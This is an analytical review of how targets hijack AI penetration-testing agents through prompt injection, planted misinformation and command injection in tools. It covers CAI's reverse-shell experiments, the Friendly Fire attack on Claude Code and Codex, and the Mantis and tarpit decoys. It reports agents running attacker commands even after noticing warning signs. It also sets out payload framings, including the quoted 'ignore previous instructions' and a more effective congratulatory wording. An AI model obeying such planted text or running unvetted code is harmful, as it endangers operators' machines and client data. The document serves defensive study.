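# Prompt injection against AI penetration-testing agents: how targets hijack them and which defences work

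## What an AI penetration-testing agent is and why its target can steer it

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Testers first define the scope and obtain authorisation, according to IEEE's *Penetration Testing*. This permission is the main difference between a test and a crime, because the techniques are the same. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into five phases. In reconnaissance, the tester collects what is known about the system, and in scanning, maps which machines answer and which programs they run. In vulnerability assessment, the tester looks for flaws in those programs, and in exploitation, uses a flaw to get in. In post-exploitation, the tester examines what an intruder could do from there, such as reaching other machines or copying data, and then writes a report.

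An AI penetration-testing agent is a language model that carries out these stages itself. It runs in a loop and uses tools, which are functions it can call, such as a network scanner, a browser or a shell (the program that executes typed commands). The person or firm running the agent is the operator, and the system under test is the target. Most of what the agent learns about the target comes from text that the target's own software sends back. Whoever controls that text has some influence over what the agent does next, and can even turn the agent against its operator.

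### One cycle of the loop

When an operator tells an agent to test a server, the model reads a block of text called its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the operator's request and a record of everything so far. The model then chooses a tool, such as a scanner, and writes the command. Ordinary software runs the command against the server and adds whatever comes back to the end of the context. The model reads the longer context and chooses again. Designers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to the open-source agent framework CAI, compares the network interfaces to sensors and the agent's network actions to a robot's movements.

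The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools, a person steps in or the software reaches a limit. The project page for VXControl's *PentAGI*, another open-source agent, gives a default limit of 100 tool calls for its main agents, and many of those calls can return new text from the target.

*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a run of the agent CAI against a practice machine from VulnHub, a library of deliberately vulnerable systems. CAI scanned the machine, found a file-transfer service open to anyone, used it to run code on the server, and searched the disk. It found a text file with a hint to check a certain script for more clues. It followed the hint, found a scrambled password, cracked it, and gained full administrator rights. The hint was a harmless part of the puzzle, but it meant that text written by the target's builder determined the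 agent's next move. The agent was working as intended, since its job includes following leads it finds on the target.

### From a human relay to teams of agents

In the first systems, a person relayed commands between the model and the target. In the experiments that led to PentestGPT, Deng and colleagues had certified testers enter each command the model proposed and report the output back, without correcting even clear errors. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers published between 2023 and June 2026 and treats this arrangement as the first of four phases. Developers next gave single agents direct access to scanners and shells, then divided the work among several agents, and most recently began training models by reinforcement learning, with rewards for verifiable successes such as gaining administrator rights. According to the survey,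 each change came about because it removed a limit on capability. The move from the first phase to the second also weakened security, because the person relaying the commands was the only one certain to see each command before it ran.

PentestGPT itself now runs without a human in the loop by default, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026). It uses Claude Code or Codex, the command-line coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, to carry out reconnaissance and exploitation and write a walkthrough. The interactive version remains available as a legacy option. CAI has also moved towards autonomy. In 2025, its creators wrote that fully autonomous security systems were premature, and they let the user interrupt the agent at any point with a keystroke. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes CAI as the system that removed PentestGPT's dependence on a human to run the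 tools, and lists human oversight as optional.

In a single-agent design, one model plans, runs the tools and interprets the results. In a multi-agent design, several models, or several copies of one model with different instructions, share the work. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes a multi-agent system of the same name, in which an orchestrator agent receives the goal and coordinates three others: a researcher, which gathers information and looks up known vulnerabilities; a developer, which plans the attack; and an executor, which runs commands in containers (isolated environments on the operator's machine). Designers usually divide the work because a long test fills a single agent's context until its reasoning degrades. He and colleagues note that spreading the material over several agents reduces how much each one has to hold.

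In both single-agent and team designs, the target's text can influence decisions. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026) argue in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that single agents are exposed because their reasoning and tool use are so closely connected, while teams add new routes for attack through the messages agents exchange and the memory they share. For example, PentAGI's orchestrator looks up similar past tasks in a long-term store before it begins, and its researcher writes findings to the same store. A false statement picked up in one test could therefore resurface in another.

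Rahul Dev T Y and Nath also rate each system's exposure to six classes of attack. They give CAI the highest rating in all six and PentestGPT a middling one for attacks on tool execution, partly because a human checks its commands. They based the ratings on published designs and did not test attacks on running systems. The PentestGPT rating fits the older, supervised version, not the current default.

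In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined the code and behaviour of 12 popular open-source agents, including all three named here. Nine of the 12 coordinate several agents. The researchers found that the 12 share a basic structure. An orchestrator, meaning here all of the controlling software, runs the loop, keeps the records and issues tool calls. A worker executes those calls, typically as raw shell commands inside a container stocked with security tools. The worker usually runs on the operator's machine, the host, and is usually the only part that touches the target directly. Three of the 12 have no container, so their commands run directly on the host.

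### Instructions and data in one context

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to the way developers build agents. They combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input with no boundary between them, so an attacker can hijack the agent by writing data that looks like instructions. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, compare this to cross-site scripting, a long-standing flaw in which a website passes on a stranger's text and the visitor's browser runs it as code.

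Developers label which parts of the input come from the system's designer, the user and the model itself. But as Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning point out, the model processes all of it in the same way, as one input, so a label can influence the model as any other text can, but it can't block anything. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*.

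In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), researchers gave an agent a shell and had it read Wikipedia pages into which they had inserted a command to look for files containing secrets and send them to a remote server. The user's request explicitly warned about malicious insertions. In the run the paper describes, the model first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed. But the page also contained a paragraph that imitated the model's style of reasoning and justified the upload, and the model went ahead as if it had reached that conclusion itself.

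Security researchers distinguish two forms of this attack by where the instruction enters. *AgentVisor* (2026) treats the agent's next tool call as a function of three inputs,

$$T = \mathcal{A}(I_{sys}, I_u, C_t),$$

where $I_{sys}$ is the developer's system instruction, $I_u$ the user's request and $C_t$ the material retrieved from outside. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user and adds a malicious instruction to $I_u$. In indirect prompt injection the user's request is harmless, and the attacker adds the instruction to $C_t$ by placing it in a web page, an email or some other content that the agent later reads. Direct injection matters little for a penetration-testing agent with a single honest operator, who has no reason to attack a tool on their own machine. Indirect injection matters a great deal, because filling $C_t$ with content from the target is how the agent works.

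Planted misinformation also enters through $C_t$, but it contains false facts instead of instructions, such as a made-up version number that sends the agent after a flaw that does not exist, a password that opens nothing, or a program that appears to be the only way to read a valuable file. Pasquini and colleagues built their main attack from the last of these because current models reliably recognise explicit injections. A filter that looks for commands addressed to the agent will not catch planted misinformation. A model trained to take orders only from its operator can still be fooled, because the operator ordered it to act on what it discovers. CAISI reserves the term "agent hijacking" for a type of indirect prompt injection, but "hijack" also suits planted misinformation, because in both cases outside content makes the agent act against its operator.

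### What sets security agents apart

CAISI ran its hijacking tests on AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. The simulated assistants had no command line, so CAISI had to add one to test whether a hijacked agent would download and run a hostile program. A penetration-testing agent already has a shell because it needs one to run scanners and exploit tools. An attacker who steers it may therefore be able to run any command the agent can execute, whereas steering an email assistant gives the attacker only what the email tools allow.

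A security agent also reads different material from an office assistant. The assistant may see an occasional malicious message among many ordinary ones, whereas an operator may point a security agent at a server precisely because it looks suspicious. The usual warning signs don't work there, because a scrambled command that would cause alarm in an invoice counts as evidence on a system under test. When Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning served CAI a web page containing an encoded command, the agent logged a vulnerability on the target and decoded the text to see what it did, which was a step towards running it. They suggest that this behaviour comes partly from training data, which includes thousands of security write-ups in which someone finds a flaw and then runs a command to exploit it.

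A list of forbidden actions is also hard to write. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath use the term "policy proximity" for the tiny difference in meaning between an authorised command and an unauthorised one. For example, testers who have broken into a target routinely open a reverse shell, which is a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine. If the agent instead opens one from the operator's machine to a stranger's, the command can look almost the same.

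The agent also holds credentials and records worth stealing. It needs a key or login for the company that supplies its model, and anyone who steals it can run up charges on the operator's account. PentestGPT's container image keeps its login tokens in storage that outlives the container, so the operator only has to log in once. PentAGI saves all commands and their outputs in a database. If a firm has several clients, a record like that would describe how to break into each of them.

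### Who can plant content, and what they gain

Pasquini and colleagues assume a weak attacker who controls the target but knows nothing about the operator or which agent is running. They consider three goals. The most ambitious is to run commands on the host. The other two are to take lasting control of the agent and use the operator's machine against other victims, and to steal secrets such as model keys and the records of other sessions. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath add a fourth goal, corrupting the test itself so that the report is wrong.

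The owner of a target is in the best position to try all this, because they decide what every file contains and how every service replies, and can adapt the replies as the agent proceeds. A company that has commissioned a test has little reason to attack the firm it hired, however. Pasquini and colleagues give hacking back in a cyber conflict as an example of when an owner might do so, and say that they use the hostile owner mainly to study how secure the agents are.

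For commissioned tests, an intruder already on the target seems the more realistic danger. Penetration tests look for weak systems, and those are where an earlier intruder is likely to be. An intruder with administrator rights can change almost anything the owner can, while one with less access may be able to change only a few files or one service's replies. Hijacking the agent would give the intruder a way from the victim's network into the tester's, which may hold data on other clients. The intruder could also use the agent to steer the test away from traces of the break-in.

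A stranger can plant text for the agent to read without any special access to the target. They can post it as a comment on the target's public website, or put it on a page or in a code repository that the agent consults during the test. PentAGI, for example, has its own browser and connects to several search engines, including one devoted to exploits. A stranger has much less control than the target's owner, because they must place the text in advance, cannot adapt it to what the agent does, and need it to work on whichever agent reads it. If it works, though, a stranger can gain about as much as the owner could, because the resulting command runs with the agent's powers whoever wrote the text.

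Rahul Dev T Y and Nath would put the owner, the intruder and the stranger in the same tier, as attackers who influence what the model reads while it runs. They consider this the most realistic of their three tiers for deployed agents. The other two require deeper access, either to the data and processes that train the model or to the tools and messages that connect its parts.

Agents used by criminals have the same weakness. Pasquini and colleagues note that criminals already use such agents in attacks, and these agents run the same loop, with the victim's text in the same context as their instructions. The owner of an attacked system can therefore try to exploit the weakness, and some owners can set decoys for hostile agents. Pasquini and colleagues have turned their manipulation techniques into BlackSea, an open-source deception system for this purpose.

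## How text from a target becomes a command on the operator's machine

Text from a target becomes a command only when something on the operator's side executes it, and researchers have found two ways this happens. In the first, the model reads the text, then calls its shell tool to run a command the attacker wants. In the second, the model copies a detail from the target, such as a username, into one of its tools, and the tool's own code executes part of that detail as a command. A careful tester would not object to anything the model did in this second case.

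A model with better judgement would close the first route but could still leave the second open. The second comes from a programming mistake that developers have long known how to fix. Researchers have demonstrated both routes against CAI.

### Four stages from a web page to a shell

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning put a hostile page on a small web server and told CAI to assess the server. CAI first requested only the headers, the technical details that a server sends ahead of a page. The server returned the standard headers of a common Python web server, and CAI continued its assessment. The researchers think this ordinary first reply built trust, but they report no comparison with an attack without it.

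In the second stage, CAI fetched the whole page, which contained a note formatted like a system message. According to the note, the page had a security vulnerability. The note also included a command to run if the user had asked for exploitation. The command was in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that anyone can decode without a key.

CAI then logged the note as a finding and decoded the command, a well-known one for opening a reverse shell to the attacker's machine. In the last stage, CAI prepared to run it as the exploitation step of its assignment, but the researchers intercepted it less than 20 seconds after CAI had first contacted the server. If the command had run, the attacker could have run commands on whichever machine executed it, which is the host unless the operator has put the agent's shell in a sandbox.

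By the fourth stage, CAI had the decoded command in its context and went ahead anyway. In its third-stage log entry, it had even written that the command would "connect back to the target". That should have been a warning, because a tester's own reverse shell connects from the target to the tester.

### Why the "treat as data" markers failed

In this run, CAI's software wrapped whatever the server returned in markers with an instruction to treat the contents as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning argue that the markers backfired because the model took them as a sign that the framework had vetted the contents. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the model gave the markers too little weight, and they report no comparison of runs with and without the markers that would distinguish the two.

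An attacker can also forge such markers, and since CAI's code is public, they can look up which ones to copy. Two of the hostile pages the researchers published begin with an imitation of the marker that closes a tool's output, so that everything after it seems to come from outside the target. A web application has the same weakness when it marks the end of a user's input with a character the user can type.

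Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning trace the failure to attention, the mechanism by which a language model lets each token (a word or a piece of one) draw on the other tokens in its context:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $q_i$ is a list of numbers representing the information relevant to token $i$, and $k_j$ is a list representing the information token $j$ can supply. Multiplying the two lists gives a score $s_{ij}$ for how well the tokens match, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the lists, keeps the scores in a workable range. The second formula turns the scores into weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the model uses these weights to mix information from the tokens. Neither formula has a term for who wrote a token, so the model scores the warning marker and the attacker's note in the same way,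 and its next action depends on the weight each one gets.

The researchers conclude that the flaw is inherent in how current models work. The formulas support a slightly narrower claim, that nothing in them guarantees marked text will get less weight. A model learns how to compute the scores during training, so a developer can train it to give less weight to marked text, but only experiments can show how reliably it does so.

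The marker's wording was poorly suited to a penetration-testing agent in any case. An office assistant that treats an email as data will summarise it without following any instructions in it, but a penetration-testing agent is supposed to act on data. If a page seems to contain a vulnerability, the agent can treat the page as data, report the vulnerability as a finding and then exploit it, while still complying with a reasonable reading of the marker.

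This is also why the attacker's framing worked so well. The note made the command conditional on the user having asked for exploitation. CAI already had standing instructions to exploit automatically where possible, so obeying the note seemed to require the same action as obeying the operator.

### How often the attack worked

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning wrote 14 variants of the attack in seven categories and tried each one ten times against CAI. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded, in a mean time of 20.1 seconds.

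| Category | How the command reached the agent | Variants | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | As a plain directive to run it | 2 | 20 of 20 |
| Encoding | Rewritten in a reversible code | 4 | 39 of 40 |
| Variable indirection | In pieces that the shell assembles | 2 | 19 of 20 |
| Script creation | As a program for the agent to save and run later | 2 | 18 of 20 |
| Look-alike characters | In unusual characters that resemble ordinary ones | 2 | 17 of 20 |
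| Python | Through the Python language instead of the shell | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| Comments | Inside comments or documentation | 1 | 7 of 10 |

The paper also gives a success rate of 100%, because each of the 14 variants worked at least once. Of the 140 individual attempts, 128 succeeded. The 100% figure is more useful to an attacker who can serve the page repeatedly, while an operator who wants to know how likely a single encounter is to go wrong needs the per-attempt rate.

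The plain directive succeeded every time, and the variants that hid the command in comments or odd characters did worse. Disguise helps a command get past a filter, and the paper describes these runs as unprotected. Differences between the smaller categories don't mean much, because seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

In the script-creation variants, the agent wrote the attacker's program itself. One page led CAI to write a complete Python reverse shell, with error handling and a loop to keep the connection open. The researchers note that this variant depends on how well the agent can write code. A more capable agent may be better at spotting a trick, but if it is fooled, it also writes better code for the attacker.

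It is not fully clear how unprotected CAI was. The results table calls the 140 attempts tests of an unprotected system, but elsewhere the paper states that each variant initially got through with guardrails active, and the run described in detail had the data markers in place. "Unprotected" probably means CAI before the researchers added their new filters. The paper also does not name the language model behind CAI, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the framework and how much to the model.

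All of this evidence comes from a single framework, CAI. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes it, while Rynning, at Oracle, discovered the flaw and reported it to the company. The affiliation is more reason for caution about the guardrails the paper proposes than about the 91.4% figure, since a company has little to gain from exaggerating how easily strangers can hijack its own product. The experiment shows that one popular agent was very easy to hijack in 2025, but it is thin evidence about security agents in general.

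### Friendly Fire

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a brief called Friendly Fire. They hijacked Claude Code and Codex while the agents were checking a third-party software library for security flaws. Neither product was designed for penetration testing, but PentestGPT now runs on top of them, and reading untrusted code for flaws is also part of penetration testing.

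Milanov and Khlaaf added files to a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library that looks up geographical coordinates. They changed the library's front-page documentation to recommend a script to contributors as a security check. The script mentioned several well-known code-checking tools and also launched a program that carried the attack. Claude Code often inspects a program's contents before running it, so they placed harmless source code next to the program and made the program resemble a compiled version of that code. They then gave the agent one short instruction, to perform security testing on the folder.

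Both agents read the documentation, looked at the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them as part of the review. In some runs they skipped the script and ran the program directly. Nothing in geopy's code called either file, so the library would have worked normally for anyone who only used it.

The added text is close to planted misinformation, though Milanov and Khlaaf call it prompt injection. None of it addressed an AI or told one to ignore its instructions. The documentation contained the kind of request that thousands of legitimate projects make of their contributors, and the harm came from its false description of the script. When the researchers directly asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the code contained any injection attempts, neither model found one.

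Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 4.8, in four versions of the command-line program between 2.1.116 and 2.1.199. Codex 0.142.4 ran with GPT-5.5. The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. This suggests that an attacker need not know which agent will read the files.

Both agents worked in a mode that lets them approve most of their own commands. In Claude Code's "auto-mode", a classifier (a second AI component) lets commands it judges safe run and asks the user about the rest. In Codex's "auto-review", a classifier answers requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as a request to run something with wider permissions than the sandbox allows. Anthropic and OpenAI both present these modes as safer than switching approval off. In the successful runs, the agent started the program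 without asking the user, so neither the agent nor the classifier stopped the attack.

The brief calls the set-up "out-of-the-box", meaning that the researchers added no plugins, external tool servers or special configuration files. They did turn on the autonomous mode, so The Hacker News (2026) is more exact in describing a stock installation with that mode switched on. This helps reconcile the brief with Vaughan's (2026) argument, in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, that Codex's default settings would block the attack. An operator who keeps the defaults may well be safer than one who turns on auto-review. But a long security review is the sort of job for which people turn it on, because otherwise they have to stay at the machine and answer questions.

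Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", without giving the number of runs or failures. The brief therefore shows that the attack is possible on four models that were current as of July 2026, but it can't support a comparison between them or with CAI's 91.4%. The attack stopped once the program had run. The agents were on a Linux system or in a container, and the researchers did not try to escape the container or gain further privileges.

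In some runs, Claude Sonnet 5 detected that the suspicious files did not belong to the official version of geopy, and Claude Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code it supposedly came from. Either finding would make a human reviewer stop, but both models ran the program anyway. CAI had likewise run the command despite logging that it would connect back to the target. Better detection alone may therefore not be enough, because a model can detect a warning sign and still not act on it.

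Milanov and Khlaaf conclude much more broadly that developers cannot fix these flaws at the level of the model, and they urge decision-makers to reconsider plans for rapid deployment of defensive AI in critical infrastructure. Their experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. One attack fooled four models, which shows that those models are unreliable judges of hostile code, and how easily it transferred suggests that the weakness is widespread. Finding out whether training could remove the weakness would require attempts to fix it.

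The brief's account of how the files could reach a victim is better supported. The library's maintainer could add them, or an intruder could break into the project and publish a tainted update. The brief cites Megalodon, a campaign reported in May 2026 that poisoned more than 5,500 GitHub repositories. Some companies install updates automatically, and a cautious one might have an AI agent check each update first. That check would then trigger the attack with nobody watching.

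The researchers told both companies about their findings and offered to help reproduce them, although neither company's policy for security reports covered the attack. They mention no reply from either company. In their public copy of the attack, they replaced the hostile program with a harmless one.

### When the tool runs the text

The second route doesn't depend on persuading the model. CAI has a tool for logging in to other machines over SSH, the standard program for running commands on a remote computer. The model supplies the machine's address, a port number, a username, a password and the command to run there. The tool inserts all five into one line of text, which the shell on the operator's machine runs to start SSH.

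Certain characters in a command line make a shell run an embedded command first and insert its output into the line. A tool that builds a command line from outside text must therefore escape those characters, so that the shell treats them as ordinary text. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-302* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, shows that CAI's developers escaped the password and the remote command but not the username, address or port. Anyone who could choose one of those three values could run a command on the operator's machine before SSH contacted anything.

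The target can control which login details the agent uses because testers look for credentials and try the ones they find. Edoardo Ottavianelli, who discovered the flaw, put a comment in a web page that looked like a note of working SSH credentials a developer had forgotten to remove. He told CAI to gather secret information from the page and evaluate the system's security. CAI found the credentials and tried to log in with them, as a human tester would have.

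Ottavianelli hid one harmless command in the username and another in the password, each of which would create a file on the host if it ran. Only the file from the username appeared. The agent had copied both details accurately, so the difference came from the escaping. Checkmarx's *Cybersecurity AI agent is Vulnerable to Command Injection (CVE-2025-67511)* suggests that attackers could probably get past the escaping of the password too, but Ottavianelli's password contained the sort of embedded command Checkmarx had in mind, and it did not run.

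The international catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-67511 and classes it as command injection, one of the oldest types of flaw in web software. A website that passes a visitor's search term to a shell has the same problem, and the remedy is the same. The program should pass each value to SSH as a separate argument that no shell interprets, or escape every value. With an AI agent, the attacker's text arrives by a different path. The model copies the values from the target, but a developer might trust them because the model fills them in on the operator's behalf.

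An operator could easily miss this attack, because the visible action is a login attempt with credentials from the target, which is normal in a test, and the hostile part is in the middle of an odd-looking username. On the first route, someone reading the agent's commands might notice an unexpected reverse shell. Making the model better at following only the operator's instructions would not help much either, because the agent was already doing its job. A model could learn to distrust strange usernames, but that would be an unreliable substitute for correct code in the tool.

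The flaw has a severity score of 9.7 out of 10 in the catalogue entry and 9.6 in OSV. Both scores are based on an attacker who needs no account on the operator's machine but does need the operator to point CAI at a malicious page.

### Whether CAI's developers have fixed it

The developers have repaired the code, and the fix has very probably reached users. There was no fix when the flaw became public in December 2025, according to MITRE's *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) vulnerable to Command Injection* (2025), the official catalogue entry. Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting cai-framework package* (2025) reports that the developers had added a fix to the main copy of the code but had not yet released it. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-67511*, a summary that Wiz generated with AI, the tool now escapes all the details with a standard Python function and checks that the port is a whole number.

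Version 0.5.10 came out on 19 December 2025, ten days after the disclosure, according to pepy.tech's *cai-framework*. OSV lists 0.5.9 as the last affected version, so 0.5.10 is probably the fixed release, although none of the advisories lists it as the fix.

A release protects only the people who install it. Over the quarter covered by Pepy.tech's download counts, version 0.5.10 made up 69.8% of CAI downloads. The other 30% or so were older versions, all of which OSV lists as vulnerable. Some downloads will have come from automated systems rather than working testers, so the share of real operators at risk could be quite different.

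Upgrading to 0.5.10 also leaves a second flaw of the same kind unfixed, CVE-2026-25130. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-303* (2026), the flaw is in CAI's file-finding tool, which passes the model's search options to a standard search program without checking them. One of those options makes the search program run another program on what it finds. In the published demonstration, a hidden comment on a web page contains instructions for the agent to use this tool with specific options, presented as part of a security audit.

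That attack combines the two routes. Text on the page first has to get the model to make the call, as in the first CAI experiment, and the tool then runs a command through what looks like a file search. CAI's designers had listed file searches as safe actions that need no user approval, so the attacker's command ran without approval too. Any system that approves commands by program name has this gap if an approved program can start other programs.

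The flaw affects every version up to and including 0.5.10, which pepy.tech lists as the latest release on PyPI, the public repository from which people install Python software. A patch existed when the advisory appeared, but the developers had not yet published it there. Alias Robotics announced a major new version in March 2026. The announcement, *CAI v1.0*, does not mention security fixes, so it is unclear whether the new version fixes either flaw. It does advertise fewer refusals, which could make the agent easier to hijack, because a refusal is one of the few things that can stop an agent on the first route. Nobody seems to have tested this.

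Larger companies have made similar mistakes in the software around their models. In August 2026 the security firm Novee presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running with default settings in the companies' own code repositories. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single public bug report could be enough to start an attack. With Google's Gemini CLI, the researchers got around the limits on which shell commands the agent could run, much as the file-search flaw gets around CAI's approval list. Google rated the problem's severity 10 out of 10 and changed how the program decides what to trust when no user is present.

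In Claude Code, the injected text led to code execution on the machine running the agent, and Anthropic issued several patches. In Codex, one stage of an automated job could write an attacker's text to a file of standing instructions that later stages would read. OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as untrusted input. All three companies treated Novee's findings as security flaws and changed the surrounding software, whereas Friendly Fire, which worked by misleading the model, fell outside the reporting policies of both companies it affected.

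### Attacks outside the laboratory

No public report confirms that a real attacker has hijacked a security agent. Researchers carried out all the attacks on CAI, and Friendly Fire ran on its researchers' own copy of a library. For CVE-2025-67511, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded only a proof of concept in December 2025, and Wiz's summary also lists no confirmed use by attackers.

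The lack of reported hijacks is weak evidence that none has happened. An intruder who got a shell on a tester's machine would want to keep it secret, and the tester might never notice. A security firm that did notice might not want to tell its clients. Some likely victims are criminals, since defenders can use systems such as Mantis to set traps for hostile agents, and criminals don't report such incidents.

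Some public web pages contain hostile text aimed at AI agents in general. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes scans for such text by Google and the security firm Forcepoint. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Forcepoint also published ten injections from live pages, and the aims of these injections included fraud, destroying data and stealing keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. By August, criminals were developing tools for these attacks, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

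None of this targets penetration testers in particular, though a security agent that browses the web during a test reads the same pages as everyone else's agent. The closest cases involve coding agents. In June 2026 the firm Tenet Security described "agentjacking", which tricks such agents into running an attacker's code (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). Tenet used fake error reports, and it claims in the title of its own account that one of them hijacked the agent of a $250 billion company, followed by more than 100 others. If the title is accurate, the technique works on agents in everyday use and not just on test machines. However, the agents were there to write and repair software, and a security firm publicised the method.

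In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added an undisclosed instruction to the project telling users' AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. The maintainer was reportedly fed up with AI-assisted programming. Milanov and Khlaaf cite the episode as a model for their own attack because the software's owner had used it to attack the agents that read it. According to them, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, while some other agents did not. The instruction was an explicit command to destroy files, which current models have learned to look for, so Claude Code's success is weak evidence of how it would handle a polite suggestion to run the project's security check.

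## Traps and false information planted by the owners of a target

Some owners attack AI agents on purpose because criminals also use them. ARTEX, an open-source framework that coordinates several attacking agents, came out in July 2026. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that spies and financially motivated criminals were using it by late August, and that some had privileged access within hours of first targeting a system. Few owners can patch that quickly, and none can patch a flaw they don't know about, but owners do control what an attacking agent reads.

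Misleading an automated attacker can also work better than blocking it. After a refusal, the attacker's software can tell that the attempt failed and try something else, but a false sign of success may make it stop. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, tested this on three tools that automatically search for ways around a chatbot's safety rules. When they replaced refusals with harmless replies that looked like successes, the tools' verified success rates fell from 6–20% to 0–2%. Penetration-testing agents are a different kind of program, but they also have to judge from the target's replies whether an attempt has worked.

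An authorised tester's agent can fall into the same traps, because the traps react to what an agent does and nothing in its traffic proves that it has permission. A client might forget to mention its decoys, or leave them running to see whether its defences detect the test. Agents that aren't testing anything are also at risk. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a legitimate agent the correct key to a records service. The agent found a planted key that looked leaked, used it instead and lost its access. This was a single run with a small model, but it undermines the usual assumption that only an intruder would touch a decoy.

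### How Mantis works

In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) describe Mantis, a program they built to use prompt injection against attackers. An owner installs it next to the real services on a machine.

The owner first sets up a decoy, a fake service with an obvious weakness. One decoy is a file-transfer server that lets anyone log in. Another is a login page open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor change a website's database query by typing part of a query into a form. The page displays a database error as a clue. Both weaknesses are common in the hacking exercises in language models' training data, so agents tend to try to exploit them. Mantis can also add a hidden hint to the line in which a service identifies itself, so that the agent learns of the weakness before trying anything.

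Mantis sends its hostile text only after the agent has broken into the decoy. The researchers give two reasons for waiting: someone who exploits a decoy probably means harm, and an agent that has just broken in is easier to steer because it is already committed to finishing the attack. The first reason doesn't hold for authorised testers, whose job is to exploit weaknesses.

The decoy hides the text in its normal reply. Control codes make the text invisible in a terminal, and on a web page Mantis also puts it in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display. The agent reads the raw reply, including the hidden text, but an operator watching the terminal would see only an ordinary login message.

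The owner chooses in advance what the text should achieve. In the counter-attack, the agent opens a reverse shell from its own machine to the owner's. Asking for this directly was unreliable because models could easily recognise the command as malicious. The researchers had more success telling the agent to download a program from the target and run it, because the agent ran it without inspecting it.

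The alternative is a tarpit, a service designed to hold the agent for as long as possible. The hidden text directs the agent to a second file server that supposedly holds the data it needs to finish the attack. Whenever the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates new subfolders with tempting names that suggest backups or credentials, and repeats the hidden text, so the tree never ends. In the experiments, the agents kept going deeper and never turned back.

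Mantis can also list thousands of folders at each level, which fills the agent's context and makes each call to the model more expensive. The cost depends on how the agent handles its memory. PentestGPT was expensive because it copies recent results into each new prompt. AutoPenAgent, which summarises them first, was cheaper, and HackingBuddyGPT, which cuts off anything above a fixed length, was cheaper still.

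### Results against the agents of 2024

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on these three agents, the only open-source ones they could find. PentestGPT needed a person to run its commands, so they added a component to run them instead. PentestGPT and AutoPenAgent ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and HackingBuddyGPT on GPT-4o only. The targets were three practice machines that the training site Hack The Box rates as very easy. The researchers ran each setup ten times and stopped each attack after 30 rounds.

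Easy machines make this a harder test for Mantis, because the agent can easily find a real flaw instead of the decoy. Without Mantis, the agents broke into each machine in 6 to 10 of 10 attempts. With it, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs. In about 95% of runs, Mantis achieved its aim, meaning that the agent missed the real target and either opened a working reverse shell or stayed in the tarpit until the rounds ran out. The researchers also tried two harder machines, but PentestGPT failed all five undefended attempts on each, so there was no successful attack for Mantis to prevent.

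When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent had botched its attack on the decoy. Exploiting the fake login page takes a correctly written request, and after a few malformed ones an agent might move on to a real service without receiving the hidden text. The open file server, which needs only an anonymous login, was the more reliable decoy. A more capable agent that was no more suspicious would make fewer such mistakes and so set off more of these traps.

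The wording of the hidden text also mattered. Pasquini and colleagues found that the common opening "ignore previous instructions" was less effective than congratulating the agent on having nearly compromised the target and presenting the next command as the step that would complete the exploit. They give no figures for this comparison. A plausible explanation is that an order to ignore earlier instructions conflicts with the operator's request and is a well-known warning sign, while the congratulatory version offers a way to achieve the operator's goal. The note that hijacked CAI worked in much the same way, as it offered a command for users who had asked for exploitation.

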